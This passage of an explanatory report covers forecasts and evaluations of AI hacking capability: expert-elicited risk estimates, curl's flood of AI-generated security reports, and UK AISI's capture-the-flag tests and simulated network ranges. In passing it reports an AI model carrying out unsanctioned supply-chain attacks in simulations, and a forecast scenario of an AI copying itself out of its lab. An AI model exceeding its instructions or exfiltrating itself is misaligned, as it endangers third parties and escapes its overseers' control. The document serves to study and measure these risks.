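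None of these polls can be scored yet. The deadline for the theft is still years away, and the other answers are thresholds rather than predictions that something will happen by a date. Figures such as 271 and 303 are also more precise than ten people's guesses can justify. Dean himself departed from the polls where his scenario assumed better security, cutting the chance that the leading Chinese company's AI could copy itself out in December 2027 from the roughly 50 per cent implied by the poll to 10 per cent.

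### From a benchmark score to an estimate of harm

A forecast of Cybench scores does not show how much damage a high-scoring model could do. Researchers have tried to estimate this through expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgments when there is too little data to measure something directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the method to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

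In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate risk using the Cybench benchmark. In their scenario, a criminal group sends deceptive emails to staff at a large US company, installs malicious software, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group would succeed in creating and deploying the malicious software, assuming that it had already completed the earlier steps and could use the AI model freely. They were told to assume that this chance would be 25 per cent without AI, a figure from professional forecasters in an earlier study.

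The researchers then presented five Cybench tasks, from easy to hard. For each, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve. They wrote down an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups of experts, then revised it. Each task took 15 minutes. Seven experts gave estimates for every task, but the researchers excluded two of them for misinterpreting the question. The published answers for the three hardest tasks come from only five people.

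| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A's final estimates | Group B's final estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The groups agreed about weak models but disagreed sharply about strong ones. Group A thought many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve the hardest tasks would help them greatly. Group B thought that real malware has to deal with many connected problems at once, which isolated puzzles don't test, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. AI evaluators and security practitioners in general disagree in a similar way. A higher Cybench score can't settle the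 groups' disagreement, because both already assumed the model solves the task.

Murray and colleagues summarise the estimates for a model that solves all of Cybench as a 40 to 65 per cent chance of success. For the hardest task in the study, however, three of the five experts gave final answers above that range and the other two gave answers below it. The discussions may have widened this disagreement. After one discussion, a member of Group B decided to think less about how hard the task was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

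Estimating harm from a Cybench score requires assuming that the fastest human team's time is a good measure of a task's difficulty, though some experts objected that a task can take long because it is tedious. The estimate also depends on whether the model solves the task reliably or only sometimes, and on how well the company defends itself. The researchers specified neither, and the experts made different assumptions. Even a perfect estimate would cover only one of the scenario's six components. If the other five stayed the same, a rise in this one from 25 per cent to between 40 and 65 per cent would multiply the expected damage by 1.6 to 2.6. But AI might also change how many criminals try, how often they try and how much each attack costs the victim.

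The same research group, at the non-profit SaferAI, has since tried to estimate those other components. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often attacks start, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage each success does. The aim is to estimate, for example, how likely a model with a given score is to cause more than a billion dollars of damage a year. Anyone could compare that estimate with recorded losses, which isn't possible with a warning that risk has increased "significantly".

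Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine kinds of attack and estimated that the AI systems of the time already increased the risk in seven. Nine human experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, and the researchers used language models to simulate experts for the rest. The human experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The simulated experts predicted smaller increases with greater certainty, but that certainty adds no evidence about real attacks. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

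### Forecasts made in 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and uplift (how much AI helps people). The survey closed on 25 January, and its questions resolve at the end of the year.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) about harm from AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical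 infrastructure.

The institute also asked about financial losses from cybercrime, as reported to the FBI. These reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case.

The two scenarios differ widely, but both forecasts imply slower growth than in recent years. Reported losses rose by about 27 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. For 2025 to 2031, the median expert's forecast implies growth of about 22 per cent a year if AI progress is rapid, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and about 14 per cent if it is slow. These experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the AI Digest respondents who did not extend the Cybench trend made forecasts that were too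 low.

The FBI's total would also be a poor measure of the skills that Cybench tests. Many respondents expected deception through fake audio, fake video and personalized messages to be a main cause of future losses. AI could therefore increase losses quickly by making fraud easier, even if models never exploited another software flaw.

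## The curl project's security reports, 2024 to 2026

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its developers estimate that the library at its core runs in about 30 billion installations, including phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. A serious flaw in it could therefore affect almost everyone, and people have searched it for vulnerabilities for decades.

In May 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained that the project had never received a valid security report made with AI help. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has collected this and several of Stenberg's later remarks. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg wrote that by autumn 2026, all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI, and invented flaws had practically disappeared. His posts are unusually good evidence of what maintainers experienced because he earns his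 living from curl, not from AI tools, and has published both complaints and praise as the reports changed.

### AI slop reports

From 2019 to January 2026, curl ran a bug bounty that paid for each valid report, from $500 for a low-severity flaw up to $10,000 for a critical one. In a talk covered by Brockmeier (2026) in *Open source security in spite of AI*, Stenberg explained how language models had upset this arrangement. Finding something to report used to take time, which deterred people with nothing useful to report. Now anyone could ask a chatbot for a security problem, tell it to make the problem sound horrible, and send the answer to curl. Many senders believed they had found a real problem.

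Maintainers call such plausible but worthless reports AI slop. One sent to curl in May 2025 described a "novel exploit" in curl's support for HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. The function supposedly at fault did not exist in curl. The sender had included a demonstration and fake output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

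Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, tried several ways to stop poor AI-generated reports. When he made reporters declare whether they had used AI, they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough. When the maintainers asked a reporter for clarification, they often just got an apology written by a chatbot, with the reporter only relaying messages.

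In mid-2025, Stenberg (2025) estimated that, of that year's reports, about 20 per cent were AI slop and only about 5 per cent had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. In a talk on 1 February 2026, he said that one report in 20 or 30 was valid, compared with one in six in the past.

The AI slop Stenberg could recognise explains only part of the fall in the share of valid reports. If one report in six was valid, and slop then grew to a fifth of the total while everything else stayed the same, the valid share would fall only to about 13 per cent. There must also have been many more bad reports of other kinds, or fewer good ones. Stenberg called a second group of bad reports "human slop" because he couldn't immediately tell that AI had written them, though he often suspected it. AI may well have caused most of the decline, but the figures aren't enough to work out how much.

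### Useful findings in the same months

On 11 August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team, whose agent had earlier found the new flaw in SQLite, reported a vulnerability in curl. This was the first report Stenberg had received in which someone seemed to have used AI to accurately identify a real security problem. He could not tell how much of the work people had done.

The next month, the researcher Joshua Rogers reported a mistake in a rarely used file-transfer feature. It would have been an official vulnerability if another fault in the same feature hadn't stopped anyone from reaching it. The developers removed the feature. Rogers then sent over 200 more suspected problems, most of them found with ZeroPath, a code analyser that uses AI. The developers made about 50 fixes from this list. The other items included some false positives and many issues too minor to fix. Rogers later sent two more lists,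 of 47 and 158 items, and Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle contributed about 20 more.

The curl developers already ran several conventional analysers on their code and fixed everything these reported, so they were surprised that AI tools still found so much. Stenberg thought they did well mainly because they could read all the code. A conventional analyser needs a working build, and nobody can build curl for every combination of operating system and optional components. The AI tools could also detect when a comment didn't match what the code did, or when curl misused another project's library.

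In the same months, the maintainers received some of the worst reports they had ever seen and some of the most useful. One obvious difference was the people involved. In January 2024, Stenberg had suspected that even a small human check would make such tools much more useful, and Rogers and Fort were specialists who used them with care. The software may also explain part of the difference, because Rogers and Fort used purpose-built analysers, whereas many of the slop reports probably came from people using ordinary chatbots.

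Slop and reports of real problems could arrive within days of each other. Stenberg's weekly email of 13 December 2025 mentions six reports in a week, of which two were clearly slop and one described a real problem. AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. By the February talk, AI tools had helped find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed.

### After the bug bounty

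curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. At the same time, it stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a platform for handling them, and moved to GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The number of reports fell substantially. GitHub proved awkward for the work, however, because the security team could not discuss a report privately among themselves or publish the invalid ones. They returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, wondered whether the lull was due to the missing money or to slop senders not yet having found the new address.

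After the number of reports rose again, Stenberg wrote in April that slop was no longer a problem and that the team was confirming 15 to 16 per cent of reports as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024. Many of the others described real bugs that had no security consequences. In one fairly typical week, the team received seven reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 11 April 2026.

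In late May, Stenberg (2026) reported in *The pressure* that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Earlier that month, 18 reports had arrived within 24 hours. In his weekly email of 18 May 2026, Stenberg compared this to two months' worth of reports two years before.

Ending the bounty probably helped to raise the average quality, since people hoping for easy money had less reason to submit reports, but it can't explain why the number of good reports rose. The more likely cause is better AI tools and more people who knew how to use them. Reporters rarely said which tools they used, but Stenberg inferred that they had used AI from the reports' wording and from highly detailed duplicates that people working separately would not have written by hand.

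### The cost of checking reports

If checking a report took two hours on average, the maintainers would spend 12 hours for each real flaw when one report in six is valid, and 50 hours when one in 25 is. Of those 50 hours, 48 would go to reports that contain no vulnerability.

Stenberg's comparisons between years also allow a rough estimate of the weekly workload. The estimates in the table start from his "more than one report per day", treated as seven a week, and use his comparisons to calculate the figures for earlier years.

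| Period | Reports a week | Share confirmed | Hours per real flaw | Hours a week | Time between real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.6 | 1 in 6 | 12 | 3 | 4 weeks |
| 2025 | 3.5 | 1 in 25 | 50 | 7 | 7 weeks |
| Spring 2026 | 7 | 15.5% | 13 | 14 | 1 week |

The two hours are an assumption. A maintainer can dismiss obvious slop in minutes, while a convincing fake or a subtle real flaw may take most of a day. If several members of the security team read the same report, the total time multiplies.

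Even so, the table shows why better reports did not reduce the maintainers' workload. By spring 2026, each real flaw took about as much checking as in 2024, but the weekly total had more than quadrupled. The table also leaves out the work of patching each real flaw, finding out when it entered the code, and publishing an advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and for the first time his wife told him she was worried about his hours.

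A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for each valid one. With one valid report in 25, curl would have kept $230 for 50 hours of checking, or less than $5 an hour. A fee might have discouraged slop in 2025, but it would not have paid for the work, and in 2026 it would mostly have penalised people who had something useful to report.

The team instead took July 2026 off from vulnerability reports, a break announced in Stenberg (2026), *curl summer of bliss*. Only customers with paid support could still get help with security problems. One person emailed a report to Stenberg anyway, and he ignored it. The maintainers used the time to resume reviewing new features and returned rested. No company bought a support contract to keep its access, which Stenberg took as a sign that commercial users weren't worried. He could not yet say whether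 attackers had benefited, though he doubted it.

Since 26 October 2026, the team has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, and curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to post them on the project's open issue tracker. More people can then help assess and fix them, but attackers can read about a flaw some weeks before the fixed version comes out. Stenberg considered this acceptable for minor flaws. His team could quickly tell that over 90 per cent of recent submissions were below high severity.

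### How serious the flaws are

In May 2026, Stenberg wrote that all the vulnerabilities found in curl over the previous few years were of low or medium severity. The most recent high-severity one was from October 2023. A scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that month had found only one more vulnerability, of low severity.

That changed on 15 September, when the team received a report of a flaw that Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* as only the third of high severity since 2021. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner, a service that runs on Anthropic's own machines and checks important open-source projects for vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). In certain circumstances, curl kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, which could in principle let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading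 a file.

An attack would be difficult because the victim would have to upload a file of roughly the right size to the attacker's server, and the attacker would have to know a lot about the software on the victim's machine. Stenberg thought that most attempts would only crash the program, so the team did not rate the flaw critical. The maintainers still confirmed it within hours and released the next version two weeks early, on 14 October. Stenberg wrote in *curl 8.23.0* that the release fixed 24 vulnerabilities.

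The statement that recent curl flaws were all minor was therefore correct in May but out of date by September. Serious flaws are still rare. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and Stenberg has described only this one as high severity.

curl then enrolled in OSS Scanner, and on 5 November it received a first batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs at all. The last was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

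How good this result is depends on what counts as a false positive. Of the 45, 40 (89 per cent) weren't vulnerabilities, but only four (9 per cent) needed no fix at all. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities can't be compared directly with the spring's 15 to 16 per cent, because the team had since become stricter about what it called a low-severity vulnerability. Even so, overrating bugs seems to be a common weakness. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working in cooperation with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues. The maintainers had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability by the time of Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026.

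Most of the bugs AI tools find in curl also involve unusual uses of it. Stenberg says that the tools try unlikely combinations of options and operations until something unexpected happens, and that many of the resulting bugs are ones no user had ever run into.

These results are better evidence of the tools' ability to find flaws than of how dangerous flaws are in software generally, because curl's mild severity ratings may not hold for other programs. curl's developers have tested and revised their code for almost thirty years, and by early May 2026 they had published 188 vulnerabilities. Three releases later, in mid-October, the total was 239. Software that has had less attention may well contain more flaws, and worse ones. Stenberg expects any project that has never used AI tools on its code to find a huge number of problems when it does.

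The number of reports curl receives may not be typical of other software either. curl is famous, and its source code is open to anyone who wants to test a new tool or make a reputation. The maintainer of an obscure program might receive no reports, even if the program has many more flaws. Outsiders also can't simply give a model the source code of closed software.

### Reports to other projects

In April 2026, Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other open-source projects were also receiving more and better reports. People from 27 projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python, Django and the Apache web server, said they were. The poll was unscientific, as he acknowledged, because many of the respondents were his friends and people who had noticed no change had less reason to reply. The published list also gives no numbers. But it covers a wide range of software, so the change at curl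 is unlikely to have come only from the project's own decisions about money and platforms.

At Stenberg's February talk, an audience member said that their project had never paid a bounty but had seen a 600 per cent increase in security reports. The person's sarcastic tone suggests that these were mostly slop. If so, rewards were not the only reason people sent slop. Stenberg is also on the security teams of a few other projects, and reports to those did not really slow down during curl's break in July.

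A commenter on *The pressure* described the Linux kernel's experience and recommended its guidance for people who use AI to find bugs, which the commenter called something "we did for the linux kernel". The commenter complained mainly about how reports are presented. AI-written reports can be long and convincing, and they list catastrophic consequences before explaining the four or five conditions those consequences depend on. A maintainer who has read such a list finds it very hard to put off dealing with the report. The commenter wanted reporters to write a short summary, leave out conjecture and always propose a patch.

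Stenberg has the same complaint about length. The best reports he receives begin with a person's brief explanation of the problem. This advice is for people with real findings, so it would have been of little use in 2025, when the main problem was the number of invented ones.

### Old complaints about newer tools

Stenberg's complaint of May 2025 was accurate when he made it. The first valid report made with AI help arrived three months later. By October he was calling Rogers's findings "truly awesome", though he kept complaining about slop, with good reason, until February 2026. By April, his February talk was badly out of date as a description of the reports curl was receiving.

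Some people still wrongly expect security reports made with AI to be false, because they judge current tools by the failings of earlier ones. Stenberg wrote in autumn 2026 that many users believed curl was suffering from a flood of invented reports, and others urged him to ignore the slop. Other critics object to AI on ethical grounds, which are unrelated to the reports' accuracy. Stenberg replies to them that a real flaw endangers users regardless of who or what found it.

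In a Tildes discussion titled *mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, one commenter doubted that a bug bounty was worth having if it would mostly attract slop. Another said the models' output had improved markedly soon after curl's bounty ended.

Stenberg's other criticisms have held up better. In November 2026 he said that AI tools still wrote reports that were much too long and were still bad at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, though he added that human reporters are bad at this too. In May he had observed that the tools found only new instances of familiar kinds of mistakes. His view of AI-written patches has softened somewhat. In February he said they were never good, but in November he said a few had been almost exactly what the code needed, though most fixes still took human effort.

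Commenters have also disagreed about how long the flood will last. In February, a reader of Brockmeier's article expected it to ease once the novelty wore off or AI companies began charging what their models really cost. Another replied that a student hoping for a programming job would gain far more from a few accepted contributions than the AI would cost. In May, a commenter on Stenberg's blog argued that curl is finite and must eventually run out of bugs.

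Stenberg has said there could be a plateau like the one that followed fuzzing. But the developers keep introducing new flaws as they fix old ones and build features. Each time curl publishes a set of vulnerabilities, researchers also give them to AI models to search for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes.

In April he thought that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and in May he raised this to at least 60. The team had confirmed 81 by November, well above both forecasts, although not all of them are published yet. It is too early to say that curl is running out of serious flaws. The batch of trivial findings in November is what one would expect if it were, but the same service had found the worst flaw in three years only seven weeks earlier.

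## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

curl's maintainers could judge AI tools only by the reports that strangers chose to send, usually without knowing which model the sender had used. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, can choose the model, the task and the computing budget, and it often gets access to models before their release. It has tested their hacking skills since 2023, and has had to build harder tests several times as the models improved.

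### Graded hacking puzzles

AISI began by questioning chatbots about hacking and then moved on to capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the collection has 95 tasks in four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The tasks cover skills such as attacking websites, breaking encryption and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI runs each task several times and reports the average success rate for each tier.

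In early 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73 per cent of the time.

AISI tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. Digital Watch reported expert-tier scores of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 for Mythos Preview, 52.4 for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead over Mythos Preview is weak evidence that it is the better model, because AISI's two scores for Mythos Preview differ by more than that. Both models scored at least 16 points higher than the other two.

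### From task times to a doubling time

A success rate for a tier is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks, so AISI also calculates a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR, a non-profit research group, developed the method for software tasks.

The calculation starts with how long each task takes a human expert. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the others. It then tests each model on every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit restricts how long the model can keep working.

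Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, and a fitted curve describes the decline. In METR's method, the chance of solving a task that takes a person *t* minutes is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply its success rate falls. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1, for example, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon.

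AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes. This means AISI would expect the model to succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in its collection.

AISI measures progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

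The revision of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months makes a large difference. A one-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 2.8 hours at the slower rate and about 5.9 hours at the faster one. After two years, the horizons would be about 8 hours and 34 hours. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, so it doesn't depend on a single outlier. But AISI had few models to work with, and even fewer for its November estimate.

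Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or part of a new, faster trend, and its tasks were too easy for it to measure how far ahead they were. To measure that, AISI had to find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80 per cent, and these models hardly failed. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit.

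The faster rate has some outside support. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Dean's hacking forecast for *AI 2027* implied about five months, much closer to AISI's February estimate than to its November one, although he defined the horizon differently.

AISI stresses that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law. But when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned at the end of November 2026 that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* cited the two doubling times as the research behind his comments. It added that the strongest models released since February were improving even faster.

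### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A real intrusion can require dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that solves separate puzzles may lose track of such a long operation. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

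The table shows AISI's published results for The Last Ones. For several older models, AISI ran more attempts with a limit of 10 million tokens than with the full 100 million.

| Model | Runs measured to 10 million tokens | Runs measured to 100 million tokens | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10 each | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 each | 5 each | 0 |
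| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 each | 10 each | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 2, later given as 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 10 | 6 |

The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps per attempt on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 also averaged about 22, according to a chart that The Decoder reproduced.

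Small differences in the number of completions may be due to chance. With three successes in ten attempts, a model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and with six it could be from about 26 to 88 per cent. The two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be equally good at The Last Ones.

The "Cooling Tower" range provides better evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview had improved. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. Neither GPT-5.5 nor the first version completed it, but the newer version did in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI concluded from the improvement between versions that a model's abilities can change noticeably without a new product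 release.

### Budgets and elicitation

Test results can understate a model's ability if the model runs out of tokens before it finishes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined this problem at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They used results from 71 CTF tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, from The Last Ones, and from five tests in other subjects. Larger token budgets substantially improved performance on the hacking tasks.

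McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. In the chart of results for The Last Ones that The Decoder described, GPT-4o's progress levels off early, while the newest models improve steeply beyond a million tokens. A test with a small budget can therefore understate the difference between old and new models. They recommend reporting results across a range of budgets, because small budgets show what almost anyone could do and large ones show what well-funded attackers could do.

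This affects AISI's doubling times, which all come from tests with the 2.5-million-token limit. AISI kept the limit low so that it could compare models over time and still see some failures. If newer models benefit most from larger budgets, progress has probably been faster for an attacker willing to pay for more tokens.

A model's score also depends on the tools and instructions it is given. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, collects examples of low scores that later teams greatly improved. Models had succeeded at 5 per cent of the buffer-overflow tasks in a set of tests from Meta. Google's Project Zero raised this to 100 per cent with straightforward changes to the agent. On a different set of hacking puzzles, Palisade raised GPT-4o's success rate from the published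 40 per cent to 92 per cent in five weeks.

Petrov and Volkov thought that many competing teams might find better methods than a single evaluator. In March 2025, they organised AI tracks at two hacking competitions run with Hack The Box, a company that provides security training. The first competition had 403 registered teams, 20 challenges and prizes of $7,500 for the AI teams. The best AI team solved 19 challenges and came 20th, which put it in the top 5 per cent of registered teams and the top 13 per cent of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge.

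Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that one of its own agents would solve about half of the challenges. That agent solved 14, but four of the seven AI agents solved 19. Testing several agents thus showed that the challenges were much easier for AI than Palisade had expected. One of the four used a system that had taken about 500 hours to develop, while another was Claude Code, an off-the-shelf programming assistant, with instructions for solving CTF tasks.

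The challenges were also easy for good human players. In Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), Hack The Box placed them at the lower end of its difficulty scale and said that people did far better on the last, multi-step problems. The company was launching a product for testing AI agents and people side by side.

The second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, was larger and harder, with 8,129 human teams and 62 challenges. The best AI agent solved 20 and came 859th, roughly in the top 10 per cent. Palisade's Claude Code agent, which had solved 19 of 20 a week earlier, solved only 5. About two thirds of the challenges required interacting with other machines, and Palisade had not designed its set-up for that. An evaluator who tried only this set-up would have badly underestimated what AI could do.

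From the Cyber Apocalypse results, Petrov and Volkov of Palisade estimated a 50 per cent time horizon of about an hour. AISI's estimate for Sonnet 4.5, a model released six months later, is 16 minutes, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. AISI requires 80 per cent success, limits the tokens and uses experts' times, whereas Palisade used the median contestant's time.

### Zero Energy

The early ranges were easy targets because AISI had planted a route to the goal, the networks were small and weakly protected, and the model started with access to them. After Mythos Preview's success, AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a range with stronger protection and no planted route.

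The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI and the US security company SpecterOps built it with signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, found no complete route to the goal.

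A model had to gain administrative control of the research network. AISI gave it no hints, login details or internet connection. OpenAI's public models have safeguards against helping with attacks, but AISI tested versions with these disabled. AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
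|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the typical run took nearly three times as long. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run.

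GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. At the same average price per token, the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows per task in its time-horizon tests would cost about $6. That budget is useful for comparing models, but a serious attacker could afford much more.

AISI had not expected any public model to solve Zero Energy in 2026. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year, but they were still too low, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Respondents to AI Digest's survey had also underestimated progress on Cybench, but AISI had far better data than most of them.

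A mistake in the range complicates the comparison with AISI's forecast. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, a stage the designers had meant to include. In Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The models still had to obtain an administrator's credentials, but Zero Energy provides no evidence about whether they could have got in from outside.

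Within the network, the test was much harder than the earlier ones. The models formed theories about how the systems worked, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The models could not have looked up a published solution, as Rohlf suspected GPT-4 of doing in 2024, because the test had no planted route and no internet connection.

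Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* concluded that the Astra models were "far more capable" than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. But AISI's results cover only OpenAI's models, and AISI plans to test other companies' models later. Mythos Preview's successes on easier ranges don't show how well it would do on Zero Energy.

Another evaluator, Irregular, also found a large improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, written after Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the model, reports that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models' results did not overlap on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra still failed more than 60 per cent of the tasks in Irregular's wider set.

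AISI has also studied whether models attack without being asked. In September 2026, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This finding concerns the model's behaviour rather than its skill, since a less skilled model could be just as likely to exceed its instructions.

### Networks without defenders

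In a company with a good security team, an intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access within minutes. AISI's early ranges had no defenders, and models were not penalised for actions that would have raised an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to incidents. A model could therefore spend 15 or 40 hours experimenting without anyone trying to remove it.

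The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That reasonably describes the models' skill on this network, since better tools, larger budgets or human guidance might improve the results. But the models might do worse against a defended company, because defenders could stop an attack that would otherwise succeed.

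Other features of the range made it easier to attack. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But Zero Energy had none of the old, neglected systems that give intruders a way into many real companies. It also had no cloud services or real users, which could make it easier or harder to attack than a typical company network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

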